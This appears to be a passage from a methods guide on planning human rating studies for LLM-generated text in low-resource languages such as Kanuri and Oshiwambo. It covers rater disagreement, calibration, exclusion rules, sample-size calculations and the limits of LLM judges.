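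DeRenzi and colleagues had a Hausa reviewer score 200 sentences from standard GPT-4o and 200 from a version they had trained further on translations. The mean scores were 5.98 and 6.00, and the interval for the difference, allowing only for the choice of sentences, is about −0.13 to 0.17. The two models therefore tied for that reviewer, but one reviewer's scores can't establish that they would tie for Hausa readers in general.

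Undecided pairs are normal even in large evaluations. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared AI judges with human votes on 33 pairs of systems, and the human votes significantly favoured one system in only 23. A partial ranking is still useful. A team might report that model A beats C and D, B beats D, and the other pairs can't yet be ordered.

A team that collects more data needs more raters if $s_d^2/k$ is the larger part of the standard error, and more sentences if the sentence part is larger. It also has to decide in advance how often to look at the results, because testing after every new rater and stopping at the first significant difference would produce far more than 5% false positives. A simple safeguard is to plan at most two rounds and test at 2.5% instead of 5% in each.

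Before adding raters, the team should look at the difference between each rater's scores for the two models. If most of these differences fall on the same side of zero, a larger panel will probably settle which model ranks higher. If they form two groups that are far apart, as they did for GPT-4o, the team should ask the raters what they saw in the text before paying for more scores.

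## When raters disagree because some judge wrongly

Hiring more raters resolves some disagreements but not others, so a team has to find out why scores differ before paying for more raters. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate four causes of disagreement: difficult items, raters' stable habits, momentary lapses, and different ideas of what the right answer is. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) classifies a score as an error if it comes from carelessness or misunderstood instructions, and as legitimate variation if the task is ambiguous or people see it differently.

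For ratings of generated text, these ideas suggest four kinds of disagreement:

| Kind | Example | Effect of adding raters |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | A tired linguist gives a 4 to a sentence that would normally get a 5 | Mostly averages out |
| Taste or dialect | A linguist marks down a word that people use only in another region | Averages out if the raters come from all the relevant regions |
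| Different readings of the instructions | One linguist scores how natural a sentence is in any language, another how natural it is as Kanuri | The mean settles on a blend of answers to two questions |
| Plain mistake | A linguist forgets the rule that text in another language gets a low score | Averages out only if opposite mistakes are equally common |

Even random error causes some bias near the ends of the scale, where it can push scores in only one direction. Suppose 5% of scores are picked without thought and spread evenly from 1 to 7, so that they average 4. A model whose mean should be 1.2 would then get 1.34, no matter how many raters took part.

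The size of a disagreement is a clue to its cause. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) separates errors that fall in a neighbouring category, which usually reflect an unclear boundary, from those that fall in distant ones. A difference between a 4 and a 5 needs no explanation, but when one linguist repeatedly gives 7s where another gives 1s, they are probably judging different things.

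Being in the minority is weaker evidence of a mistake. Chew and colleagues analysed a dataset in which four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence followed from the other, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, the same people judged all the labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing whose they were. They mostly stood by their unusual answers. The odds that a label departed from the consensus were nine times as high on ambiguous pairs as on other pairs, but the odds that the person who gave it later rejected it were only 0.68 times as high. The first figure is partly circular, because the researchers identified ambiguous pairs from the labels themselves.

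A similar second round would take little effort in Kanuri. The team could show the three linguists who liked GPT-4o a few of its sentences again and ask what language the sentences are in and why they deserve a 7. If a linguist replied "I missed that", the rating was probably a mistake, whereas "you asked whether it was natural" would suggest that the linguist had read the question differently. *EVADE* (2025) examines whether LLMs can write and check such explanations, but this is unlikely to work for a language they can barely write.

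### A shared mistake doesn't average out

Suppose a share *p* of all suitable raters makes the same mistake, which raises their scores for one model by Δ points. The expected mean of a panel is then

$$\text{correct mean} + p\,\Delta$$

and the mistake also adds $p(1-p)\Delta^2/k$ to the variance of that mean. Adding raters reduces the variance, but the bias of $p\Delta$ does not depend on *k*.

The reconstructed Kanuri means are 1.2 for seven linguists, 4.1 for one and 6.8 for two. If the lead reviewer is right that Hausa text should have received low scores, GPT-4o's correct mean is about 1.2, and the average of all ten linguists, 2.61, is 1.41 points too high. The table assumes that Kanuri linguists in general are split in the same way.

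| Linguists | Expected mean | Standard error | Typical distance from 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.61 | 1.31 | 1.92 |
| 10 | 2.61 | 0.72 | 1.58 |
| 30 | 2.61 | 0.41 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 2.61 | 0.23 | 1.43 |

With 100 linguists, the 95% interval would be narrow but wrong, running from about 2.2 to 3.1. Comparing models doesn't help either. Subtracting one model's mean from another's cancels out leniency, but not this mistake, because it affects only the model that wrote Hausa.

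Using the median instead of the mean would help if fewer than half of raters make the mistake, and adding raters would then make the median more likely to be correct. If 30% make it, the median rater is one of them in 22% of panels of three, 16% of panels of five and 5% of panels of fifteen. But if the mistake is more common than the correct reading, which ten linguists can't rule out for Kanuri, a larger panel makes the median more likely to be wrong.

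### Dropping the three linguists

The lead reviewer's account suggests a quick repair, which is to leave out the three linguists who rated GPT-4o highest. The results would look much better:

| | All ten linguists | Without the three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's mean | 2.61 | 1.0 to 1.4 |
| Width of the 95% t interval | About 3.4 | At most 0.4 |
| Votes on GPT-4o against any other model | 7 to 3 against | 7 to 0 against |
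| p-value of the sign test | 0.34 | 0.016 |

The interval is narrow because the raters who disagreed were removed, not because there is new evidence. A team that liked GPT-4o could just as easily drop the other seven raters and report a mean of about 5.9. The method would also distort the results of a panel in which nobody had made a mistake. If ten raters' means are normally distributed, leaving out the three highest lowers the panel's mean by almost half a standard deviation on average. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineering and computer science, therefore advises against excluding data because of the outcome being measured.

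Dropping the three raters would also waste ratings that may be good. Each of them scored 300 sentences by the other three models, and the ten linguists broadly agreed on how those models ranked, even though their scores often differed.

The lead reviewer may still be right that the high scores are wrong. That would be because the sentences are in Hausa, which the team can check without looking at anyone's scores. Two people who haven't seen the ratings could identify the language of all 400 sentences. The team could then apply the rule in the instructions to all ten linguists' scores, for example by counting any sentence in another language as a 1. GPT-4o would probably end up close to 1 this way too, and the team would keep the three linguists' other 900 scores. The team should publish the original scores next to the corrected ones.

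### Rules fixed before the scores arrive

Some raters do have to be excluded. The engineering guide recommends writing the exclusion rules before collecting data, reporting how many cases each rule removed, and showing the results with and without the exclusions if the difference matters. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) reports an online study with 200 participants and two preregistered exclusion rules. The minimum time of four minutes excluded nobody, and a check of response quality excluded four people.

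*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) recruited 100 people to judge English text and excluded the 10% who said they weren't native speakers or had ignored an instruction to take part only once. It also proposed removing people who contradict themselves, defined as those whose estimated probabilities of preferring X to Y and Y to X add up to more than 1.1. This rule uses people's answers but is fair to both systems because it applies regardless of which one a person prefers. A rating study could do something similar by showing a few sentences twice and excluding raters whose two scores for the same sentence are far apart.

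None of these rules would have excluded the three Kanuri linguists, who were native speakers, finished the work, and may have rated consistently.

Calibration sentences, whose correct scores the team already knows, are more likely to catch such a problem. *Play Favorites* (2025) checked its trained raters in two ways. It tested them on texts that the researchers had deliberately damaged to deserve a low score on a particular quality. It also had more experienced raters score a random sample of 210 texts, and the regular raters matched them 91% of the time on average and at least 84% of the time on every quality. A Kanuri project probably has no more expert team, but it can write a dozen calibration sentences with two or three trusted speakers.

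Known-bad sentences only catch the mistakes they are designed for. Scrambled Kanuri would not have revealed the problem with GPT-4o, because a rater who gives fluent Hausa a 7 would still give scrambled Kanuri a 1. The known-bad sentences therefore have to include fluent Hausa. With five Hausa sentences, the team could exclude any rater who scores two or more of the five above 3. A careful linguist who slips on 5% of such sentences would fail this test 2% of the time, while a rater who judges naturalness in any language would almost certainly fail. The team also needs known-good sentences, or a rater who gives everything a 1 would pass.

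A calibration test should include only clear cases. If the "correct" scores depend on one region's vocabulary, the test will remove speakers of other dialects, and the remaining raters will agree because they share a dialect. The test also works best before the main task. When only ten linguists are available, it makes more sense to explain the instructions again to someone who fails than to lose that person.

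### Asking which language the text is in

A rater may give a text a readability score of 1 because it is in broken Kanuri or because it is in excellent Hausa instead. These problems need different remedies, so a separate question should ask which language the text is in. CLEAR Global likewise recommends identifying the language of a text as a separate step in any multilingual system.

The Kanuri linguists also judged whether all the words in each sentence were Kanuri. If the three linguists who gave GPT-4o's sentences a 7 marked the words as not Kanuri, they noticed the Hausa and thought it didn't matter. If they marked the words as Kanuri, they mistook the Hausa for Kanuri. The published analysis breaks down only readability by linguist, so it doesn't show which happened.

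Knowing the language could also have led the team to a possible cause. The prompt template that DeRenzi and colleagues published has a placeholder for the target language, followed by two sample sentences in Hausa that show the output format. If the team used this template unchanged for Kanuri, GPT-4o may have copied the language of the samples. That can't be the whole explanation, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly wrote Kanuri, but replacing the samples would be an easy test.

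GPT-4.5's sentences are harder to score because they are mostly Kanuri but often switch into Hausa. A rule against text in another language doesn't settle how to score a sentence that is two thirds Kanuri. CLEAR Global, whose linguists did the rating, writes that mixing languages is "the norm rather than the exception" in African text and speech, and that benchmarks shouldn't filter it out as noise. Someone who hears Kanuri and Hausa mixed every day could reasonably call such a sentence natural. Some mixed text might also be useful for training speech recognition, which has to cope with how people talk.

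Ratings from the same project suggest that linguists are sometimes lenient about this. They marked 93% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Wolof sentences as grammatical, but judged all the words to be valid Wolof in only 66%. So they accepted at least 27% of the sentences as grammatical despite finding an invalid word in them. The mean readability was still 5.77. The figures don't show whether the invalid words were loanwords, misspellings or made up.

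But people don't switch languages at random, and a model that lacks a Kanuri word may insert a Hausa one where no speaker would. The lead reviewer's description fits either case. A better questionnaire would therefore ask two things before readability:

1. Is the sentence in Kanuri, mostly in Kanuri, mostly in another language, or entirely in another language?
2. If it mixes languages, would Kanuri speakers mix them like this?

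Linguists may still disagree on the second question, but their disagreement is then about how people speak, which more raters from more places can help establish. The team must also decide in advance whether mixed text suits its purpose, because raters can't decide that for it.

### Retraining, adjudication and the Thai bar exam

Training raters on the instructions does not eliminate disagreement. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), 15 native Korean speakers scored LLM responses from 1 to 5. They had a detailed rubric, a model answer worth 5 points and a 30-minute training session. Two raters scored each response. They gave the same score only 52.2% of the time and differed by more than two points in 17.1% of cases. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have prevented even worse disagreement.

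A rubric can also have a gap that raters won't find through practice until they meet a case it doesn't cover. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three qualified examiners grade 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam on a scale from 0 to 10. All three used the official grading rules and the same model answers, but their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.36.

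Three answers to one question account for 72% of the squared disagreement among the examiners, as calculated from the published scores. All three reached the right conclusion but didn't cite the decisive section of the law. Examiner A gave them 1, 1 and 2, while examiners B and C gave them between 6 and 8. The rules award 0 to 1 points for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 points for one with good reasoning, but they don't specify which range applies when the citation is missing.

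| | Alpha |
|---|---|
| All 15 answers, three examiners | 0.36 |
| Without the three contested answers | 0.73 |
| All 15 answers, without examiner A | 0.76 |

Dropping examiner A improves alpha as much as dropping the three answers, but it treats a gap in the rules as one person's error, even though Akarajaradwong and colleagues consider both readings legitimate. Setting the answers aside shows where the gap is, and one more sentence in the rules would close it. Removing the largest disagreements will raise alpha in almost any dataset, so the increase alone is weak evidence. It is stronger evidence that the three answers share a feature anyone can see without knowing the scores. The study is also small, and the 95% interval for the alpha of 0.36 runs from −0.09 to 0.71.

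In Kanuri, the lead reviewer said that the instructions did cover the disputed case. That is a better argument against the three high scorers than their being outvoted by seven linguists. Examiner A was also outvoted, by B and C, and 22 of 26 LLM judges scored the contested answers in or near B and C's range. Using an LLM to settle the disagreement would have added another vote for the majority without showing that A was wrong.

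The Thai researchers deliberately held no calibration session, because it would have hidden the split they wanted to study. A team comparing models should calibrate its raters by running a small pilot, looking for sentences they disagree on, clarifying the instructions and then having everyone rate new sentences. Retraining only the raters in the minority would again select people by their answers, and would reveal to them which answer the team wants.

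In adjudication, another expert decides the disputed cases. This works well for questions of fact, such as which language a sentence is in. For questions of taste, it replaces the panel's views with one person's, so the team should keep the original scores.

### A planned protocol for Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama

*The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* combines several of these methods in a plan for two Oshiwambo dialects. The human ratings are due in the first quarter of 2027, so there are no results yet. The procedure for each dialect is:

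1. Recruit about 5 to 10 native speakers from the project's volunteers, plus one or two academic raters if possible.
2. Show them example translations for every score on the scale.
3. Have them rate 50 translated items from 1 to 5, once for preserving the meaning and once for fluency. They don't know which system produced a translation, and the order is random.
4. Include 5 to 10 known-good and known-bad translations in each session, and filter out raters whose scores for these fall outside an acceptable range.
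5. Send items on which raters differ by two points or more to an outside academic reader, and publish that reader's notes.
6. Report alpha for the volunteers alone and with the academic raters included.

The volunteers already support the project, which the plan acknowledges as its main weakness. The project will publish their dialects, regions, age bands and professions in aggregate. The benchmark also tests the handling of mixed language, with at least 30 of its 600 source items containing or calling for English loanwords.

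The fluency scale measures whether a translation reads naturally to a fluent speaker, but it has no rule for natural text in the wrong dialect. Speakers of Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama understand each other, so raters could split much as they did over Hausa. The designers also plan to set some translation systems that don't support Oshiwambo to Tswana, a related language, and expect that the output may be Tswana. Asking raters which language each translation is in and adding a few calibration items in the wrong dialect would deal with both problems.

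A gap of two points is a sensible trigger for adjudication with two raters, but a larger panel will reach it by chance more often. Suppose each rater gives an item its correct score of 3 with a probability of 70%, and a 2 or a 4 with a probability of 15% each. Two raters would differ by two points on 4.5% of such items. At least one pair would do so on 28% of items with five raters, and on 63% with ten. The outside reader could end up deciding most of the items. It would be better to adjudicate when the scores form two groups, or when at least two raters are far from the rest.

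The plan also has two translators independently translate the same 30 items into each dialect. It keeps both versions and treats neither as the correct one. This makes sense because two good translations can differ, whereas a rater who misread the scale has given a wrong score.

### When disagreement is worth keeping

Some researchers think that teams remove too much disagreement. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) notes that removing it is widespread, and doesn't assume in advance that variation in labels is either signal or noise. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* argues that genuine variation shouldn't be eliminated. It cites an analysis of two datasets of people's preferences between LLM answers, in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples. Fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure error.

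Evidence from languages without a fixed standard strongly supports this view. DeRenzi and colleagues had native speakers check the words that their speech recognisers most often appeared to get wrong. The speakers accepted all 19 Dholuo words and all 20 Hausa words, often because the recogniser had used a different but legitimate spelling. In Chichewa, they accepted only 2 of 20. Assuming that every departure from the reference was a mistake would therefore have been wrong for Dholuo and Hausa, though mostly right for Chichewa.

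The argument applies less well to the dispute over GPT-4o. Preference between two answers is a matter of opinion, so a preference dataset should record minority views, but there is usually a correct answer to whether a sentence is in Kanuri or Hausa. If three linguists got it wrong, the team can learn something about its instructions from their scores, but nothing about how well GPT-4o writes Kanuri.

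For GPT-4.5's mixed sentences, the disagreement may well be worth keeping, but an average would hide it. The team could report how many linguists accept the mixing, and give separate mean scores for those who do and those who don't. Ten linguists are enough to do this roughly. With two or three, a lone dissenter could be the panel's only speaker of a dialect or the only person who misread the instructions, and the team couldn't tell which from the scores alone.

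## Choosing the number of raters and sentences

A team can plan the size of a rating study in five steps:

1. Decide on the aim and the smallest difference that would matter.
2. Run a small crossed pilot.
3. Estimate the variance components from the pilot.
4. Calculate the number of raters (*k*) and of sentences per model (*n*).
5. Simulate the planned study to check that it would usually find a difference of that size.

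The team should base the smallest difference that matters on how it will use the text, not on what its budget lets it detect. On the 1 to 7 scale, a model leads by half a point on average if it scores one point higher on half the sentences and the same on the rest. If a half-point lead wouldn't change which model the team picks, the team can plan to detect a larger difference and save a lot of work.

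### Calculating the numbers

Suppose the aim is to compare two models that the same people rate. The usual target is 80% power, meaning that if the true difference is δ, 80% of such studies would find a significant one. In the normal approximation, δ then has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 is there because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. Putting this into the earlier formula for the variance of a difference and solving for *k* gives

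$$k = \frac{V_{\text{interaction}} + V_{\text{residual}}/n}{\delta^2/15.7 - V_{\text{sentence}}/n}$$

where 15.7 is 2 × 2.80². The invented variances were 0.5 for leniency, 0.3 for the interaction, 1.0 for sentences and 1.0 for the residual. Leniency cancels out of the comparison. For a one-point difference and 100 sentences per model,

$$k = \frac{0.3 + 0.01}{0.0637 - 0.01} \approx 5.8$$

so the study needs about 6 raters. For half a point it needs about 52, or 23 if they each read 400 sentences per model. The table gives more combinations, rounded to the nearest whole number.

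| Sentences per model | Raters for 1 point | Raters for 0.75 points | Raters for 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 | 20 | Impossible |
| 100 | 6 | 12 | 52 |
| 200 | 5 | 10 | 28 |
| 400 | 5 | 9 | 23 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 8 | 19 |

With 100 sentences per model, detecting a half-point difference between models takes nine times as many raters as detecting a one-point difference, because the choice of sentences alone accounts for most of the allowable error at half a point. With fewer than 63 sentences per model, no number of raters is enough to detect a half-point difference.

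The plan with 52 raters needs fewer scores in total, 5,200 per model against 9,200 for the plan with 23. A team that can't find 52 speakers will still prefer 23, but each rater would have to read 800 sentences for two models, twice as many as each Kanuri linguist read. Having both models translate the same source sentences could also reduce the number of scores needed. If that cancelled half of the sentence variance, 28 raters and 100 sentences would be enough for half a point.

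Small panels need somewhat more raters than the table shows, because the team must estimate the error from its few raters and use the wider t interval. With six raters, the team would detect a one-point difference only about 62% of the time, and reaching 80% takes eight or nine. The plan with 23 raters needs only two more. Comparing all six pairs of four models with a Bonferroni correction raises the requirement from six raters to ten, even before the t correction.

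The number of raters needed also depends on the aim of the evaluation. To show that a model whose true mean is 5.5 exceeds a threshold of 5.0, a team needs about 37 raters with 100 sentences, because rater leniency now counts as error. To show that two equally good models differ by less than half a point, it needs about 32 raters with 400 sentences. If the team wants reliable scores for single sentences, only the number of raters matters, and the team can calculate it with the Spearman-Brown formula.

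### What a pilot can tell

A reasonable pilot has five raters, four models and 30 sentences per model. Each rater scores all 120 sentences, and the lme4 formula given earlier is fitted to the resulting 600 scores to estimate the variance components. The estimate of the sentence variance will be accurate to within about 30%, but the estimate of the interaction variance, which matters most for the number of raters, will be much less certain.

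If the pilot's estimate of the interaction variance is 0.3, the 95% interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.82 (assuming normally distributed effects and a negligible residual). The number of raters needed for a one-point difference could then be between 3 and 15. For a half-point difference with 400 sentences, it could be between 12 and 61. If the pilot had included only two of the four models, the interval for the variance would run from 0.11 to 2.5. Adding raters or models to the pilot narrows these ranges, but adding sentences hardly does.

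One compromise is to use the same calculation to find a value that the true variance has only a 20% chance of exceeding, and to plan with that value. Here it is 0.46, which raises the number of raters needed from 6 to 9. If the pilot's variance estimate is zero or negative, the team should instead use a value from a larger study of a similar task.

A pilot can also miss a split in the panel. If three in ten speakers read the instructions differently, as may have happened in Kanuri, a pilot of five would include none of them 17% of the time. The team should still check each pilot rater's mean score for each model, because any visible split is a reason to fix the instructions before calculating anything. If the instructions change, the pilot scores can't be combined with the later ones. If they don't change, the team can keep the pilot scores for the main study, provided it decided to do so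 in advance and didn't choose the final size based on which model was ahead.

### Checking the plan by simulation

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, plan the size of a study by fitting a statistical model to existing ratings, generating artificial ratings for many possible sizes, and testing each artificial dataset. For a crossed rating study, the same idea takes these steps:

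1. Draw a leniency for each rater, an interaction for each rater and model, and a quality for each sentence, using the estimated variances.
2. Add these up with a residual for each score, and add δ to every score of one model. Round the scores to whole numbers and cut them off at 1 and 7.
3. Calculate the interval for the difference exactly as in the planned analysis.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and count how often the interval excludes zero. This measures the power to within about two percentage points.
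5. Do it all again with δ set to zero. The interval should now exclude zero about 5% of the time.

A simulation can include complications that the formula leaves out. For instance, some raters may drop out halfway, or both models may be so bad that most scores are 1s, which makes the measured difference between them smaller than the real one.

The team should also test its plan against a pessimistic case in which raters fall into two groups. The reconstructed Kanuri means for GPT-4o had a standard deviation of 2.26. With that much disagreement, detecting a one-point difference between GPT-4o and a model that all raters scored the same would take about 40 linguists instead of 6, even without any error from the choice of sentences. If the plan fails, the money is probably better spent on clearer instructions and calibration sentences than on a few more raters.

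### More ratings per sentence or more sentences?

Two recent studies of how to spend a fixed budget of ratings seem to contradict the machine translation advice to rate each item once. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the smallest sufficient budget almost always had more than ten ratings per item. Homan and colleagues found that a comparison based on mean absolute error needed at least 25 ratings per item, even with 1,000 items.

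Pandita and colleagues fitted a statistical model to five sets of human labels, covering toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive content and two questions about job-related tweets. They then simulated a good model and a slightly worse one, varying the number of ratings per item from 1 to 500 and the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000. The table shows the smallest total that gave a significant difference between the two models when they changed the worse model's label probabilities by 30%, with the best number of ratings per item in brackets.

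| Dataset | Matching the majority label | Matching the spread of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 (1 per item) | 1,000 (120 per item) |
| DICES | 1,000 (1 per item) | 500 (80 per item) |
| D3code | 2,500 (2 per item) | 1,000 (140 per item) |
| Jobs, question 1 | 250 (1 per item) | 250 (40 per item) |
| Jobs, question 3 | 500 (100 per item) | 250 (240 per item) |

The best number of raters per item depends mostly on the measure. For matching the majority label, one or two ratings per item were best in four of the five datasets. In one example with 2,500 Toxicity ratings, the better model had the higher accuracy in 86% of simulations with one rating per item, 65% with ten and 41% with a hundred. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary by two of the researchers, recommends more items for checking agreement with the majority and more raters for capturing the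 range of opinion.

The right-hand column also has some strange designs. A budget of 1,000 ratings with 120 per item covers only eight comments, and a budget of 250 with 240 per item covers a single tweet. This works in the simulation because the worse model is worse by the same proportion on every item. A real model might write one good Kanuri sentence and then a bad one, so the result of a study of eight sentences would depend mostly on chance. The number of ratings per item also determined how many answers each simulated model gave, so part of the benefit of more ratings per item came from sampling the models more often. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check their results by collecting new data.

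Mean absolute error favours many ratings per item for a different reason. Noise in the human score makes even a perfect prediction look wrong, and adding items can't correct this because absolute errors are never negative, so they don't cancel out. Suppose people would on average score an item 3.0, model A predicts 3.0 and model B predicts 3.5. If single ratings vary around 3.0 with a standard deviation of 1, model A's average error against one rating is 0.80 and model B's is 0.90, a gap of only 0.10. Against the average of 25 ratings, the errors are 0.16 and 0.50.

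Mean quality ratings don't have this problem. One person's score for a sentence may be too high or too low, but these errors cancel out over many sentences. Riley and colleagues were ranking translation systems by their mean ratings, which is why single ratings of more documents worked better for them. They also used trained professionals, whose disagreements added less noise than the choice of documents did. Even in machine translation, the advice depends on the aim. Riley and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which Graham and colleagues sought accurate scores for single segments and found that each segment needed at least 15 ratings.

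The number of ratings per item also differs from the number of people. Homan and colleagues treat every rating as independent, which they say is valid if, for example, each rater scores at most one item. Under that one-item limit, 1,000 items with 25 ratings each would take 25,000 people. In a low-resource study, a few people each read many sentences. The number of people matters far more there than the number of ratings per sentence, as the earlier comparison of designs with 300 ratings showed.

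When people rate many items each, studies that treat ratings as independent also understate the best number of ratings per item for measuring the spread of labels. In their later study, Pandita and colleagues tracked who gave each label and found that the best number of ratings per item for measuring label error rose from 40 to 100 in DICES and from 9 to 20 in Toxicity.

A team that wants to compare mean quality should therefore find as many raters as it can and spread them over many sentences, with some overlap. It needs many ratings per sentence only if it wants to assess individual sentences or the range of opinion.

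### When only two or three speakers are available

Before settling for two raters, a team should ask whether more people would take part if each rated fewer sentences. Two people rating 200 sentences each per model and ten people rating 40 each both produce 400 scores per model. With the invented variances, the standard error of the difference is 0.56 with two raters and 0.34 with ten.

If there are only two or three speakers, the study can still be useful if the team claims less. The table shows the typical half-width of a 95% interval for the difference between two models, with 100 sentences per model.

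| What the claim covers | Two raters | Three raters |
|---|---|---|
| Only these raters | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| All suitable readers, with variances from a larger study | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| All suitable readers, with only the panel's own scores | 7.3 | 2.0 |

In the top row, the panel is fixed, so the error comes only from the sentences and the residual. Researchers can then report that both raters scored model A higher, by 0.4 and 0.9 points, but not that model A writes better Kanuri.

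The middle row assumes that these raters disagree about models as much as those in the larger study did. This is a big assumption, so the team should state where the variances came from. The middle row is still more sensible than the bottom row, where an interval for two raters is wider than the whole scale.

Paired comparisons suit very small panels. Both models translate the same source sentence, and the rater sees the two versions in random order, without the models' names, and chooses the better one. The rater doesn't have to decide what a 5 means on a rating scale, and the difficulty of the source sentence affects both versions. If one speaker prefers model A in 65 of 100 pairs, the 95% interval is about 55% to 74%, which is clear evidence that this speaker prefers A. The team should report each person's result separately, since 200 choices by two people are not 200 independent votes.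 The comparisons also don't show whether either version is good enough to use, so the team should ask about that separately.

A small study is more valuable if the team publishes every rater's scores along with the sentences. If another team later finds a third speaker, that person can score the same sentences, and the panel grows from two raters to three without anyone repeating work. The models may be out of date by then, but the scores will still help others estimate how much speakers of the language disagree. In a small community, people may recognise the raters even without names, so the team has to ask for the raters' consent before publishing.

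### LLM judges as a supplement

There seems to be little research on using LLMs as raters in low-resource languages, where human raters can be scarce. For the survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings*, Doğruöz and colleagues (2026) searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language technology papers, as it stood in November 2025. They found 650 papers about LLM judges, but only 33 used them in multilingual or low-resource settings, and some of those 33 covered several large languages but no low-resource one. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it will have missed some relevant work. According to the survey, the 33 papers mostly used a single judge model and tended to rely too heavily on its judgments.

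Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) report results in *M-GATE* that look much better. In one part of the benchmark, a model translates an English sentence into another language and back, and three small LLMs score from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived. Three linguists also scored 300 of these round trips. The correlation between the LLMs' average score and the linguists' was 0.80 for high-resource languages, 0.77 for the middle group and 0.78 for low-resource languages (Tagalog, Assamese, Tigrinya and Dzongkha). The 95% interval for the low-resource correlation is 0.67 to 0.86.

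But the LLMs and the linguists compared only pairs of English sentences and saw no text in those languages, which is why their agreement didn't depend on the language in between. The figures therefore don't show that an LLM can judge Tigrinya text. They may also be higher than in normal use, because the researchers chose equal numbers of good and bad round trips, and a wide range of quality raises a correlation.

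Round-trip translation can also miss the kind of error that caused the trouble in Kanuri. If a model writes good Hausa when asked for Kanuri and then translates the Hausa correctly back into English, the score is high because the meaning hasn't changed.

Another part of M-GATE directly tests whether LLMs notice grammatical errors in 30 languages. The best of 53 models scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the models tended to accept incorrect sentences. These scores understate the models' general ability, since linguists wrote the sentences to trick LLMs and the researchers kept the hardest ones. The models also date from June 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Still, a judge that overlooks errors will give scores that are too high. An older study, *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*, found such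 a bias by comparing LLM scores with 20,000 human judgments in eight languages.

Using many LLMs doesn't help much, because they make similar mistakes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models judge how English sentences relate to each other, such as whether one follows from another. Many people had already answered the same questions. Together, the models matched the spread of human answers about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would. The researchers extrapolate that adding more models of the same kind would hardly raise this number.

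An LLM judge can still save human work if people check a random sample of its scores. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many human reviews to keep. In the simplest version, the LLM scores all *N* texts, a person scores a random subset, and the team corrects the LLM's average by the average gap between the two in that subset. Suppose that *h* human reviews would be enough without an LLM, and that the LLM's scores explain a share *R*² of the variation in the human ones. The number of human reviews still needed is then

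$$\frac{N(1-R^2)}{N/h - R^2}$$

In Kim's example, *h* is 200 and *R*² is 0.7. If the LLM scores 2,000 texts, 65 human reviews are enough. Having the LLM score more texts can reduce the number of human reviews needed, but not below 60.

For a low-resource language, *R*² may be far lower. In the Hitu ratings described at the start, the rank correlation between the LLM and the native speakers was 0.15. If we treat that as an ordinary correlation, *R*² is about 0.02, and even unlimited LLM scores would save only about 4 of the 200 reviews. Kim also warns that a small pilot can overestimate *R*², which would lead the team to collect too few human reviews.

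The correction works even when the LLM is badly biased, as long as people score a random subset. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method with LLM judges that were too generous, made the same errors as each other, or failed together on 8% of the items. The results stayed valid in all three cases because they depended on the random human checks, not on the judges' accuracy. If people check only the sentences that look doubtful, this guarantee is lost unless the analysis accounts for that selection.

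However, Kim's formula covers only one human rater and treats that person's scores as the truth. An LLM judge can therefore reduce the number of sentences each person rates, but not the number of raters needed. In the plan with 6 raters and 100 sentences per model, 81% of the variance comes from the rater-by-model interaction, which LLM scores don't reduce. Even if an LLM perfectly predicted the panel's scores for unlimited further sentences, the standard error would fall only from 0.35 to 0.32.

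The saving is greater in plans where each rater reads a lot. In the study with 23 raters and 400 sentences per model, each rater would have to read only about 170 sentences per model if an LLM scored 4,000 from each model and could predict the panel's average scores with an *R*² of 0.6. That *R*² would be optimistic for Kanuri, so the team should measure it before relying on it.

Some human scores may not be a good enough reference either. *Judging Instruction Responses in a Low-Resource Language*, a study of LLM judges in Basque, therefore also measures how well its human raters agree. A team should measure this too and always publish the result from the human scores alone. It should also give the LLM the calibration sentences, including the fluent ones in the wrong language.

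### A reporting checklist

A report on a rating study should include:

- the aim, the smallest difference that mattered, and how the team chose the numbers of raters and sentences
- the number of different people who rated, the number of sentences per model, the number of ratings per sentence, and whether everyone rated everything
- how the team found the raters, their dialects and reading skills, and any connection to the project
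- the full instructions, with an example for each score and the rule for text that is partly or wholly in another language
- the exact models, prompts and dates
- the rules for excluding raters or scores, when the team wrote them, how many cases each rule removed, and the results of any calibration test
- each rater's mean score for each model
- the difference between each pair of models with its confidence interval, what the interval allows for (new raters, new sentences or both), and any correction for multiple comparisons
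- which pairs are tied and which are undecided
- the estimated variance components and, for any ICC, its version and the sentences it covers
- whether the conclusions are about these raters or about readers in general
- for any LLM judge, its agreement with people on text in this language, how the team chose the sentences that people checked, and the result without the LLM
- every score, with the sentence and an anonymous ID for the rater, if the raters have agreed to this
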